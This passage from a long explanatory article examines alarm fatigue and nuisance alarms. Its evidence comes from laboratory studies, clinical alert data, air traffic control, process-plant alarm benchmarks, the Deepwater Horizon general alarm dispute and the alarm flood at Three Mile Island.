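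Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable and annoying that people come to distrust the whole system, or that the many alerts interrupted the steering. Students may also have looked at the gauge ahead of time so that they could judge the next alarm faster. This would have been sensible, since the aid sounded in 72 of the 80 trials and they could expect to need the gauge almost every time. The researchers doubt this third explanation because these students ended up slower to decide, but the experiment was not designed to separate the three.

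Other experiments have had more mixed results. *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights* (Wickens, Dixon and colleagues, 2005) tracked the eyes of people flying simulated drones. An aid that often missed problems drew their eyes away from a surveillance task, and one that often gave false alarms made them slower to look at the gauges after an alert, as the simple theory predicts. Manzey and colleagues found that false alarms did not affect reliance. Their students trusted the system's silence when it was usually correct, however many false alarms the system gave.

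False alarms do not always harm a person's other work. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots followed cockpit traffic alerts less as the alerts became more prone to false alarms, and their flying improved. This may differ from Dixon's result because checking each doubtful alarm takes attention from the main task, while ignoring it frees that attention.

### The 70% threshold

A poor aid may be worse than none if it slows people down. In 2007, Wickens and Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be to help rather than hurt. *Separation Management*, a 2012 report by Rein, Masalonis and colleagues for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes Wickens and Dixon's method. They collected 16 studies in which people did a task both with and without an imperfect aid. They scored the 35 comparisons from these studies as positive if the aid significantly helped, negative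 if it significantly hurt and zero if there was no significant difference. They then fitted a line through the scores against the aid's reliability, the share of all cases that it judged correctly. The line crossed zero at 70% reliability, with a 95% confidence interval from 63% to 77%.

Rein and colleagues repeated the analysis using effect sizes instead of statistical significance. They dropped seven studies that lacked a suitable comparison and added three others. Their line crossed zero, the point where an aid neither helps nor hurts performance, at 65% reliability, but the confidence interval ran from 39% to 72%. Only two of their 12 studies found that an aid made performance worse, and both came from the same research group and used similar flying tasks. Without those two, there would be no crossing point. The two analyses also share most of their studies, so the second does not independently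 confirm the first.

The bigger problem is that reliability is a poor measure for safety alarms, because it counts every case in which the aid correctly stays silent. When a hazard is rare, nearly all cases are of this kind. The detector in the earlier worked example is 95% reliable, although about 98% of its alarms are false. For the same hazard, which is present in 1 case in 1,000, an alarm that never sounded would be 99.9% reliable.

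Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with the FAA's Conflict Probe, software that predicts up to 20 minutes ahead whether two aircraft will come too close. Its reliability was above 72% when they counted a large set of aircraft pairs that the software had correctly not flagged, but below 39% when they counted none. They also found no statistically reliable link between the share of alarms that were real and the benefit of an aid.

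The 70% figure comes from experiments in which the hazard was usually common and people could always see the underlying data, so it does not show that an alarm is worse than nothing if fewer than 70% of its alerts are real. For someone with no other source of information, even a weak alarm may be the only warning available.

### Overload or habituation in prescribing

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate overload from habituation, which they call desensitization, in ordinary medical practice. They used three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in a network of community health centres in and around New York City. The software showed them about 1.27 million reminders, such as to give a vaccine or order a diabetes test, and about 326,000 alerts on drug interactions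 and allergies.

If overload caused alert fatigue, clinicians with more work, sicker patients or more uninformative alerts should have accepted fewer alerts. The researchers could not judge the usefulness of over a million alerts by hand, so they used repeats as a measure of uninformative alerts, counting those shown more than once to the same clinician for the same patient within a year. About a quarter of the reminders and a third of the drug alerts were repeats. If habituation was the cause, clinicians should have accepted a new reminder often at first and less often over time.

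Clinicians who received more reminders accepted a smaller share of them. The acceptance rate was 30% lower for each additional reminder per visit (rate ratio 0.70, 95% confidence interval 0.60 to 0.82) and 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats (0.90, 0.86 to 0.95). The number of patients or visits a year made no difference. The pattern for drug alerts was similar but mostly not significant after adjustment, because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them and the rate had little room to fall.

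A 30% drop in the acceptance rate with each added reminder is large enough to cancel the benefit of adding one. A typical clinician in the study received about three reminders per visit and accepted about a fifth of them, or 0.6 per visit. At four reminders, the estimate implies an acceptance rate of 14%, or 0.56 accepted per visit, and at five, about 0.49. This is roughly what would happen if clinicians had time to act on only a fixed number of reminders, but it would also happen if only a fixed number were worth acting on.

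To test for habituation, the researchers followed six new reminders. Only one, a flu-vaccine reminder for patients over 65, showed an early peak and then a decline, probably because more patients had been vaccinated elsewhere by later in the season. The researchers found no evidence of habituation and concluded that uninformative alerts combined with complex work were the better explanation.

Their evidence against habituation is weaker than their evidence on the number of reminders. With only six new reminders, and clinicians accepting about a fifth of reminders overall, a gradual decline would be hard to see. The centres had also used the same record system since 2003. Clinicians who already received thousands of reminders a year may have become habituated to reminders in general before the new ones appeared, in which case acceptance of the new ones would not have peaked early. The researchers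 say that heavy exposure may have masked both kinds of effect.

Overload doesn't fully explain the results either. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, although the drug alerts should have competed for the same attention. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured factor, such as patients who take many drugs. As with renewed prescriptions, a clinician who overrides a repeated alert may also be keeping to an earlier decision. Clinicians who had overridden the first reminder for a patient had an 88% chance of overriding a later one, compared with 52% for those who had accepted the first. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58%.

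Other studies support overload more directly. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomised trial in which public health agencies sent messages by email, fax or text. For each extra message a week, the odds that recipients remembered the content fell by 41%. In another study, experts reviewed overrides of alerts about the blood thinner warfarin, and the only factor linked to inappropriate overrides was the number of less important alerts that appeared at the same time. However, the 2006 review by van der Sijs and others found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that doctors overrode.

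The main evidence for habituation in medicine is a controlled study by Embi and Leonard, published in 2012. Their alerts asked doctors to consider a patient for a clinical trial. Doctors responded to about half of the alerts at first and to about 35% after 36 weeks. Ancker and colleagues give the decline as 2.7% a week, but those figures imply a relative decline of about 1% a week. At that pace, a reminder with a 20% acceptance rate would fall to about 15% in six months. Ancker's study of six reminders could easily have missed a change of that size, so the two studies' results conflict less than their conclusions do.

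The type of request may also matter. A trial alert repeatedly prompts doctors to refer patients, which usually benefits the patient being seen less than a reminder about an overdue test. Doctors may also have referred their most suitable patients early, leaving fewer good reasons to respond to later alerts. Responses could then have declined in the same way even if doctors were paying just as much attention.

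### Air traffic controllers

Frequent false alarms do not always teach people to ignore alarms. Air traffic controllers receive an alert when software predicts that two aircraft will come too close. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) used radar tracks around 497 of these alerts, 47% of them false, to examine whether and how quickly aircraft changed course and whether they came too close. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more true alerts that went unanswered or were answered late, nor more cases of aircraft coming too close. Controllers had often acted before the alert appeared.

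This is good evidence from professionals doing their real job, but facilities also differ in traffic and staffing, which could hide an effect of false alerts. Also, more than half of the alerts were true, whereas people in Getty's experiment slowed down only when a quarter were true. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) covers a West African system in which experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false. The American result may not hold at that rate of false alerts.

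Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, also estimated a higher American rate, with nuisances making up 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in en-route centres. But their estimate relies partly on whether controllers responded, so it could include real alerts that controllers wrongly ignored.

Unlike the students in Manzey's first experiment, controllers can see the aircraft on the radar screen, so an alert only adds to what they already know, and they can check it in a moment. Manzey and colleagues tested the effect of such independent information in a second experiment, in which 80 other students did the same task but could look up a container's true state. Each check took about eight seconds, during which the students could not order supplies.

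The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when students could easily check the alarms. Even in the group where only 10% of the alarms were real, students checked most of them and made the right decision on 98%, and none ignored nearly all of them. In a third experiment, checking an alarm took longer, about 14 seconds, but only three of 60 students ignored more than 80% of the alarms. A fourth experiment added another task, and the heavier workload did affect the result. Making alarms easy to check therefore protects against distrust, though too heavy a workload can weaken that protection.

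In the groups where half or fewer of the alarms were real, students who could check alarms completed about 19% fewer supply orders than those who could not. Students also worried more about misses than the payments justified. When 90% of alarms were real, students mostly accepted the 10% risk of responding to a false alarm, but when only 10% were real, they would not accept the 10% risk of missing a real one.

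The same cost rule can include checking. Let k be the cost of a check that always reveals the truth. Ignoring an alarm costs p × L on average, responding without checking costs C, and checking first costs k + p × C. Checking is the cheapest choice when

k < p × (L − C) and k < (1 − p) × C

Suppose only 1.9% of alarms are real, and we assign a loss of 10 to each response and 1,000 to each missed real alarm. The expected loss per alarm is 19 if staff ignore it, 10 if they respond at once, and about 1.2 if they first do a check with a loss of 1 and respond only if the alarm is real. A quick check is therefore worthwhile even when nearly every alarm is false. But if the loss is only 200 for a miss and 5 for a check, ignoring the alarm has the lowest expected loss, at 3.8, compared with 5.2 for checking and 10 for responding.

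Expertise may also partly explain why controllers respond well, since experience helps them recognise false alerts quickly, which lowers k. It cannot be the whole explanation, because Manzey's students had no expertise and still stopped ignoring alarms once they could check them. Experience also does not always speed up responses, as the more experienced nurses in Philadelphia were slower.

### When ignoring an alarm is rational

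No single mechanism explains all of these observations. Distrust fits the laboratory results best, because people's responses changed when the experimenters changed the share of real alarms. Few people matched their response rate exactly to that share, and many chose the strategy that gave the best results. Habituation is the best explanation for the security warnings, where changing only their appearance kept attention up, and a plausible one for Embi and Leonard's trial alerts. Overload fits the public health messages and, less certainly, Ancker's reminders. None of the three is needed to explain the controllers' behaviour, since they had better information than the alert gave them.

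People who ignore an unreliable alarm for good reason are still using information. A student who ignores alarms that are 10% reliable would answer them if they became 90% reliable, and an air traffic controller might disregard an alert after seeing that the two aircraft are diverging. A hospital doctor quoted in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* said the alerts there were so ineffective that staff didn't rely on them and therefore felt no fatigue. Not relying on the alerts may be a reasonable response to a bad system, but it means staff would probably leave a rare good alert unread.

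People who dismiss alerts out of habit do so regardless of the content. The Rotterdam residents who could not remember an alert they had just overridden had not read it, so they could not have judged it irrelevant. Some of the Leuven doctors gave the usual explanation, that two blood thinners did not overlap, even for patients who were taking both. Reading an alert usually takes very little effort, so by the rule above it is worth doing even if few alerts are real and the harm is only moderately serious.

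Reading an alert is a useful check only if the text helps the reader tell a real hazard from a false one. If an alert names the same two drugs in the same words for every patient, a doctor who reads it carefully for the fiftieth time learns nothing new about the fiftieth patient and has to open the chart to find out whether this case is different. Skipping that text loses little, but the habit can carry over to alerts that do contain something new, and a doctor who dismisses alerts unread cannot know which ones those are.

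## Nuisance alarms in process plants and how operators silence them

A doctor who dismisses a drug alert unread still gets the next one, but operators in refineries and chemical plants can often change the alarm itself, for example by moving its limit or switching it off. They have good reason to want to, because a control room can have thousands of alarms, many of them useless.

### Why plants have so many alarms

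In older control rooms, each alarm had its own lamp on a panel, wired to an instrument in the plant. An engineer who wanted another alarm had to find space on the panel and pay for the wiring, which was a reason to ask whether the operator needed it. Most plants now run on a distributed control system, a network of computers that already receives the measurements, so adding an alarm takes little more than typing in a limit. ABB Review (2007), a magazine published by a maker of these systems, calls it "very easy to configure large numbers of isolated alarms". OE Digital's *Cause for alarm* describes an offshore platform with more than 10,000 alarms on about 5,000 measuring points.

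Engineers also have reasons to keep adding alarms. When they discover a new way for equipment to fail, they add an alarm for it, and EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* warns that the total can eventually overload the operator and cause failures itself. Safety analyses also encourage new alarms. Atkinson's *Measuring the Human Response to Alarms* (2015) reports that analysts often assume, without any real justification, that an operator will fail to respond to an alarm only one time in ten. Under that assumption, a new alarm appears to make an accident ten times less likely at almost no cost, but the analysis leaves out the attention it takes from all the other alarms.

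### The common faults

A chattering alarm switches on and off repeatedly because the reading hovers around the limit. Suppose a tank's high-level alarm sounds at 90%, and ripples move the reading between 89.8% and 90.2%. Each ripple can set off a new alarm. *Alarm Management By the Numbers*, an article by VanCamp, a product manager at the automation company Emerson, gives the most common criterion for chattering as three or more activations within a minute.

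The usual remedy is a deadband, a gap between the reading that starts the alarm and the one that clears it. *OperAItor* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to run chemical processes, gives the rule that an alarm with limit L and deadband h starts when the reading reaches L and clears only when the reading falls below L − h. With a deadband of 2 points, the tank alarm would sound once at 90% and stay on until the level dropped below 88%. If the deadband is too wide, the alarm stays on long after the level is back to normal.

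A standing alarm, which VanCamp calls stale, stays on for a long time, usually defined as more than 24 hours. A common example is a low-flow alarm on a spare pump that is off on purpose. Standing alarms fill the alarm list and make new alarms harder to spot. They are also hard to count because a control system logs when an alarm starts and ends, so an alarm that stays on throughout the period under review does not appear in that period's log.

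Duplicate alarms report one problem several times. When a pump stops unexpectedly, the operator may get separate alarms for the pump, low flow and low pressure at its outlet. Other alarms, such as a message that a routine stage has finished, require no action. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, states in *Why is alarm management an issue?* that every alarm should have a defined response, which would rule out such messages as alarms.

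Priorities are meant to help operators when several alarms arrive together, but they don't help if most alarms have the same priority. Some plants never change the default setting. In others, engineers assign a priority by imagining that the operator and then the automatic protection fail, and that somebody then makes another mistake. VanCamp points out that almost any alarm looks critical by that reasoning. At the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, where an explosion occurred in 1994, 87% of alarms had "high" priority, according to Process Engineering's *Managing alarms to eliminate overload* (2002).

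Most of these alarms are true. The spare pump, for example, really does have no flow, so a more accurate sensor would not help.

A few sources often cause most of a plant's alarms. VanCamp describes a common pattern in which ten of a plant's many thousands of alarm sources produce about 80% of its alarms. HPOG's *Alarm handling*, a briefing on human factors in the oil and gas industry, gives an example in which nine alarms caused 85% of the alarm activity. One alarm sounded 921 times in a week, or about once every 11 minutes.

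### The 1998 study for the Health and Safety Executive

Bransby and Jenkinson surveyed alarm systems in chemical and power plants for HSE, visiting sites and giving operators questionnaires. They published the results in *Alarming performance* (1998), four years after the Milford Haven explosion. The average rate was about five alarms every ten minutes, or 720 a day, according to Reising and Montgomery's *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005). The guide *Alarm management*, on the website Human Factors 101, reports that the study found the problems at Milford Haven to be widespread in industry and preventable.

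To measure how useful the alarms were, Bransby and Jenkinson also asked operators to put each alarm into one of five categories: it led to an action, it led to a check, the operator noted it, it was of little use, or it was a nuisance. They weighted the categories and combined the answers into a score for the plant. They called the weights "fairly arbitrary" but thought them adequate for comparing plants. EEMUA 191, the industry's main guide to alarms, adopted the questionnaire in 1999 and suggested a target score below 2.0. Later editions kept the target, but the 2013 edition omitted the warning that the figure came from experience and not theory.

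The questionnaire is useful only if different operators judge the same alarm alike, which nobody had tested before Atkinson. In his study, trained operators with at least three years' experience worked through scripted faults in a simulator at a British plant, while the alarms sounded as they would in the real control room. In the larger of two exercises, 13 operators rated the same 28 alarms. Atkinson measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.18 in this exercise and 0.20 in the other, far below the 0.67 that statisticians usually want even for tentative conclusions.

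All 13 operators agreed on only one of the 28 alarms. On another, two operators acted, three made a check, three only noted it, and five thought it of little use. Since they had the same training and saw the same events, the disagreement must come from the questionnaire, the operators' habits or the alarms themselves. Atkinson thinks the category names may be partly to blame, because an operator who acts on an alarm has also checked and noted it. He also suggests that low agreement could mean an alarm is ambiguous.

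Across all 357 ratings in that exercise, operators said that 47% of the alarms led to an action and another 26% to a check. They rated only 6% as a nuisance or of little use. These figures are not estimates for real plants, because the tutors had scripted a fault behind the alarms and the exercise lasted only about 90 minutes, too short for most standing alarms to become a nuisance.

The low agreement doesn't affect the rate of five alarms every ten minutes, which is a count. But it does weaken the questionnaire results, which Bransby and Jenkinson used to support the idea that computer-based systems produce more spurious alarms than hard-wired panels. The scores for the two kinds of plant were close, and Atkinson argues that the questionnaire is too unreliable to support the claim. Computers have clearly made alarms cheaper to add, but this comparison is weak evidence that they made more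 alarms spurious.

### How many alarms an operator can handle

EEMUA, a British association of companies that use engineering equipment, based much of its guide on the HSE study. The guide is now in its fourth edition, *Alarm Systems* (2024). ISA-18.2 (first issued in 2009) and the international standard IEC 62682 (2014) use much the same benchmarks. All three treat 12 alarms an hour, or two every ten minutes, as the most that one operator can manage over the long term. EEMUA also recommends an average below one every ten minutes in normal running and has a separate scale for the ten minutes after a major upset. Reising and Montgomery reproduce both scales and add their own labels for two ranges that EEMUA left undescribed (2 to 5 alarms in normal running and 10 to 20 after an upset).

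| Alarms in ten minutes | Normal running | After a major upset |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 | Very likely acceptable | Should be manageable |
| 1 to 2 | Manageable | Should be manageable |
| 2 to 5 | Possibly over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 5 to 10 | Likely over-demanding | Should be manageable |
| 10 to 20 | Very likely unacceptable | Possibly hard to cope with |
| 20 to 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Hard to cope with |
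| Over 100 | Very likely unacceptable | Definitely excessive |

According to EEMUA, operators may struggle with even fewer than ten alarms after an upset if several need a complex response, and they will very likely abandon the alarm system if there are more than 100.

EEMUA defines an alarm flood as starting with a ten-minute period that has more than ten new alarms and ending with one that has fewer than five. The lower threshold for the end keeps one flood from being counted as several when the rate hovers around ten. Digital Refining's *Alarm floods and plant incidents* gives the ISA-18.2 threshold as ten or more alarms per operator, so a period with exactly ten would start a flood under that definition but not under EEMUA's. The usual recommendation is that about 80% of alarms should be low priority, 15% medium and 5% high.

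VanCamp, a voting member of the ISA committee, acknowledges that these numbers are based mainly on the practical experience of the companies on the committees, and says that more research on human performance is still needed. The upset limit has the best support. In a 2004 study, Reising and others timed operators on video as they dealt with upsets in a simulator, and estimated that an alarm took about 49 seconds on average. Research on workload suggests that people should not be busy more than 80% of the time, so operators should have about 61 seconds per alarm. One alarm a minute, or ten in ten minutes, is therefore close to the limit, which supports a benchmark that EEMUA had already published. The time per alarm would be different with another plant or a better screen.

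Nobody seems to have derived the limits for normal running this way. At 49 seconds each, two alarms every ten minutes would take up only about 16% of an operator's time. The lower limit makes sense because the operator also has to run the plant, but the calculation doesn't show why it should be two alarms rather than three.

Reising and Montgomery compared the benchmarks with records from 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants, mostly in North America in the early 2000s. The average was 2.3 alarms every ten minutes, less than half the HSE figure. About a third of the consoles met the recommendation of fewer than one, and about a quarter more were in the manageable range. The companies tended to submit data from their better consoles, so the industry as a whole was probably worse. ABB Review described more than 2,000 alarms a day per operator, or about 14 every ten minutes,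 as typical of many plants. ABB sells alarm systems, and the article gives this as a general figure, so it deserves less weight than the console records.

Alarm rates were much higher during upsets than in normal running. Of the 37 consoles, 35 had at least one ten-minute period with more than 30 alarms, and 24 had one with more than 100. The other two never had more than 20 in ten minutes, but they may not have had a serious upset during the study.

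Operators at the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, received 3,712 alarms in the nearly 12 hours before a fatal fire in September 2022, according to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical accidents. That is about 52 every ten minutes. The benchmarks apply to each operator, and several people were at the controls, so the rate for one person was lower. The Board still concluded that excessive alarms contributed to delays and errors.

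A monthly average can hide a flood like this. Spread over 30 days, 3,712 alarms add only about 0.9 alarms per ten minutes to the average, so a console that otherwise averaged 0.9 would finish the month at about 1.8, within the manageable range. In its *Recommendation Status Change Summary*, the Board asked the refinery to stop judging its alarms by one monthly average and to analyse individual floods. The refinery's new owner now measures floods daily as well as monthly.

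Plants may also give too many alarms high priority. *Best practice management of industrial process control alarm floods* (Guy, 2016), a student dissertation with data from two companies, found that the share of high-priority alarms was five to six times the recommended limit. A plant can also meet every numerical target and still have poor alarms, for example if it deletes the useful ones. *Quality vs. quantity of alarm messages* criticises the standard measures for this reason, and argues for judging alarms by how informative they are and whether the operator can act on them.

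### Ways to silence an alarm

Operators can silence an alarm in several ways, and some of them are much easier to forget than others.

| Action | What happens to the alarm | Record | How people lose track of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledge it unread | The horn stops, but the alarm stays on the list while the condition lasts | The time of the key press | It scrolls off the screen when other alarms arrive |
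| Shelve it | It leaves the main list for a time | An entry in the list of shelved alarms | Operators keep shelving it again |
| Move its limit | It sounds later, or not at all | The new setting, if anyone compares it with the approved one | People assume that the old limit still applies |
| Disable it | It never sounds | A setting in the control system | Nothing brings it back |

Acknowledging an alarm leaves the most complete log of any silencing method, though also the least reliable, because the log records when someone pressed a key and not whether they read the message. OE Digital describes operators in an alarm flood who effectively abandon the alarm system and acknowledge alarms without looking at them. Chattering alarms encourage the same habit. Stanton et al., in *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, found that operators acknowledged repeating alarms before working out where they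 came from. A manager who looked only at acknowledgement times might mistake this habit for a fast response.

Shelving is the safest way to deal with a known nuisance, such as an alarm from a faulty sensor awaiting repair. It needs a way to bring the alarm back, typically a timer. *Alarm system management procedures*, guidance reproduced on an engineers' forum, calls for controls of this kind on shelving and other suppression. A list of shelved alarms also helps because the next shift can check it. By 2002, Emerson's control system showed all suppressed alarms in a single summary. VanCamp warns, however, that suppressing a standing alarm improves a plant's statistics without fixing the condition that caused it, so managers should read the list of suppressed alarms alongside the number of standing ones.

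Moving an alarm's limit to silence it is sometimes legitimate fine-tuning, but it leaves the operator less time to respond. If a tank fills by one percentage point a minute and overflows at 100%, moving the alarm from 90% to 95% cuts the operator's time from ten minutes to five. The alarm list does not show that the limit has moved. Engineers can find moved limits by comparing the control system with a master database of approved settings. By 2002 Honeywell was selling software that made this comparison and could restore the approved limits automatically.

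Disabling an alarm also removes it from the alarm list, where it then looks the same as an alarm whose reading is normal. The next crew therefore has no reason to ask about it, even if the people who disabled it may remember why they did. In some control systems this setting is called "inhibited", and it became the subject of a dispute after the Deepwater Horizon explosion.

### The general alarm on the Deepwater Horizon

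On 20 April 2010 gas escaped from the Macondo oil well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig that Transocean owned and operated for BP. Eleven people died. That July, Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified to a federal panel that the general alarm had been set to "inhibited". In his account, reported in WBUR's *Worker* (2010), the sensors for fire, explosive gas and toxic gas still worked and sent their readings to a computer, but the rig-wide sirens and lights did not come on automatically. Williams said he had asked about the setting in 2009 and was told that the company didn't want false alarms to wake people at 3 a.m.

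According to Beahm, Williams said the order came from the offshore installation manager, the senior person on the rig, on down. He testified that he had reported the setting to his supervisors, who told him to leave it. He thought a fully working system would probably have sounded before the explosion. Fox News' *Rig Worker* reports that the crew instead had to raise the alarm over the loudspeakers.

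Transocean disputed the impression that the crew had no warning. It produced statements from crew members who said they had heard alarms, and part of an April inspection report on the gas detectors, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Technician for Deepwater Horizon testifies that warning system disabled*. The statements may not contradict Williams, because the crew could have heard local alarms or the loudspeakers.

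gCaptain's *Critical Alarms*, an article on a maritime news site, argues that "inhibited" did not mean disabled. On this reading, the setting stopped the computer from sounding the alarm across the rig by itself, but the two people on watch on the bridge still received it and could sound the general alarm by hand. The article also rejects the explanation about sleep and puts the setting down to the rig having enough people on watch to make automatic action unnecessary. Williams had direct knowledge of the setting but only second-hand knowledge of the reason for it, so his testimony is stronger on the first point than on the second.

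In *Deepwater Horizon alarms were switched off 'to help workers sleep'*, a thread on the same site's forum, someone who claimed to have worked on the system wrote that emergency shutdowns still tripped when the general alarm was inhibited. He added that moving equipment in and out of the drilling floor used to set off a gas sensor below it. Nobody has verified the post, but it describes a typical nuisance alarm, with a cause that the crew knew and could not easily remove.

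Both sides agree that a person had to sound the general alarm. According to Atkinson's summary of the Chief Counsel's Report of the national commission on the spill (2011), multiple gas alarms went off at once on the bridge, where the operator on duty had 18 months' experience. The report quotes a description of the screen: "there were so many alarms, there were hundreds on that page". The rig had no clearly defined action for several simultaneous gas alarms. Atkinson, citing the report, writes that the general alarm never sounded, although accounts of the alarms that night differ.

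The inhibited setting would have mattered less on a quiet night with a single gas alarm, which a watchkeeper could have checked before deciding what to do. Instead, it removed the backup when the watchkeeper was least able to cope. It is impossible to know how many people an automatic alarm would have saved, since that depends on how long before the explosion it would have sounded and whether a crew used to false alarms would have acted on it.

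Plants can protect people's sleep without giving up automatic alarms as a backup. *Cryogenics and purification systems of the ICARUS T600 detector installation at Fermilab* (2025) describes a cooling plant for a particle detector at Fermilab, a US physics laboratory, that sends critical alarms to staff at any hour but holds non-critical ones until business hours. The forum poster recalled that on another rig, the Deepwater Millennium, the bridge had two minutes to acknowledge an alarm before the general alarm went off by itself, so the crew rarely had a reason to inhibit anything.

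## Alarm floods at Three Mile Island and Milford Haven

An alarm flood usually means something has already gone wrong. One failure can push dozens of measurements past their limits, so operators get the most alarms when they have the least time to read them. Official investigators documented this at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where a reactor core overheated in 1979, and at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, where escaping fuel exploded in 1994. Both investigations compared the signals in the control room with what the operators did.

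### Three Mile Island, 28 March 1979

The plant's Unit 2 reactor heated water that circulated under enough pressure to stop it boiling. This water passed through steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water, called feedwater, into steam that drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, partly full of water with steam above it, kept the reactor's water at the right pressure. A relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too far and closed once it fell. If the relief valve stuck open, operators could close a block valve between it and the tank.

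Shortly after 4 a.m. the feedwater pumps stopped. The reactor's water heated up and expanded, the relief valve opened, and eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the reactor shut down automatically. The plant had worked as designed up to this point. The relief valve should have closed 13 seconds into the accident, but it stuck open for 2 hours and 22 minutes. A reactor core keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so it still needs water. In the first 100 minutes the system lost about 32,000 gallons, more than a third of its capacity, partly through the valve and partly because the operators were draining off what they thought was surplus.

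A light in the control room led the operators to believe that the valve had closed, but the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. No instrument showed the valve's actual position.

Two minutes into the accident, emergency pumps started automatically and injected about 1,000 gallons of water a minute. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that these pumps, if left running, would have prevented damage to the core even with the relief valve stuck open. But about two and a half minutes after they started, Edward Frederick, one of the two operators at the controls, turned one pump off and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute. He had seen the water level in the pressurizer rising fast, and the operators had been trained not to let the system fill completely, because its pressure would then be hard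 to control. Soon afterwards, water in the reactor began turning to steam, which pushed more water up into the pressurizer, so the level there kept rising while the system as a whole was losing water.

The alarms had begun before any of these decisions. The plant had over 1,500 alarms, and about 100 more went off within minutes of the first. The control room had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The other operator, Craig Faust, later testified that he "would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel" because it gave the crew no useful information. Researchers later measured 49 seconds per alarm in a simulator of a different kind of plant. At that rate, 100 alarms would take one person more than 80 minutes.

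A computer printed the alarms in order, which could have helped the crew work out which came first. But the printer fell more than an hour behind, and at one point jammed and lost part of the record.

The crew had a second fault to deal with. Emergency feedwater pumps had started as designed, but no water was reaching the steam generators because a valve on each of the two supply lines was shut. A yellow maintenance tag covered one of the two lights that showed this, and nobody knows why the crew missed the other. Faust found the shut valves and opened them eight minutes into the accident. The delay had no significant effect on the outcome, but it added to the confusion while the crew looked for the main problem.

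The initial flood doesn't account for everything the crew missed. Signs of the leak kept appearing over the next two hours:

| Time | Sign of a leak or of steam in the reactor | Crew's response |
|---|---|---|
| 4:11 | Alarm for high water in the sump, a pit that collects water in the reactor building | Did not conclude that the reactor was losing water |
| 4:20 | Neutron count in the core above normal | Did not recognise it as a sign of steam |
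| Between 4:20 and 4:39 | More than 6 feet of water in the sump | Turned off the sump pumps |
| Shortly after 5:00 | Violent shaking in the four pumps that moved water through the core | Turned off two pumps at 5:14 and the others at 5:41 |
| About 6:00 | Radiation alarms in the reactor building | Closed the block valve at 6:22 |

The water in the sump is the most revealing case because the crew did notice it. A colleague in another building phoned Frederick to report the level, and the control room computer confirmed it. Frederick didn't know where the water was coming from and didn't want to pump possibly radioactive water out of the building, so he recommended turning off the sump pumps. He was being careful about contamination, but he did not realize what the water meant for the reactor. He already had the information, though fewer alarms might have given him more time to think about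 it.

### The hot drain pipe

The crew also had a reading that pointed directly to the relief valve, the temperature of the pipe that drained water and steam from it. According to one emergency procedure, 200°F indicated an open relief valve. Another called for closing the block valve at 130°F.

During the accident the recorded temperature reached 285°F. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, recalled seeing readings of around 230°F, above both limits. He and his crew dismissed them because the pipe was normally hot from a slight leak in the relief valve or another valve. Zewe told the investigators that the logs showed about 198°F before the accident and that he remembered readings just over 200°F.

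This failure was different from the alarm flood. Zewe saw the reading and remembered it, but he distrusted it because the plant had run for weeks with a leaking valve, which easily explained one more high reading. The earlier readings were nuisances rather than false alarms, because a valve really was leaking. The plant had also been running well above the 130°F limit, so the crew had in effect stopped following that procedure before the accident began.

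The crew had good reason to distrust the 200°F limit, because a normal reading of 198°F left almost no margin between a small leak and an open valve. But comparing the temperature itself with the logs would still have shown a large change, since a reading of 285°F was 87 degrees above the usual one. Even 230°F was unusually high.

Zewe's other explanation was that the valve had just opened and the pipe needed time to cool. This was reasonable in the first few minutes, since a valve that opened and closed normally would also heat the pipe. It became less plausible as the pipe stayed hot, because residual heat should have faded by an hour into the accident, while a stuck valve would keep sending hot fluid through the pipe.

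The crew could have found out whether the relief valve was open by closing the block valve and watching the pressure. When they closed the block valve at 6:22, the loss of water stopped and the pressure began to rise. By the rule for deciding whether to check an alarm, this was worth doing even if an open relief valve seemed unlikely, because it took little effort and a mistake could destroy the core. But the rule only helps people who have some doubt, and the crew thought the relief valve was closed, which the light seemed to confirm.

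The operators at Three Mile Island trusted a misleading indicator light over an accurate temperature reading because their experience with the leaking valve had taught them to doubt the temperature. They probably had no similar reason to doubt the light.

### How the President's Commission weighed the causes

Other investigations blamed operator error. The President's Commission agreed that the operators turned a minor incident into a serious accident, but it thought operator error did not explain why they acted as they did. It listed their training first among the reasons and called it "greatly deficient". Training had prepared them for normal operation but not for a confusing accident, and even senior operators did not understand the reactor well enough to work out what was happening.

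The written procedures were also confusing and could lead an operator to take the wrong action. The procedure for a stuck relief valve omitted the fact that the reactor would keep losing water until someone closed the block valve.

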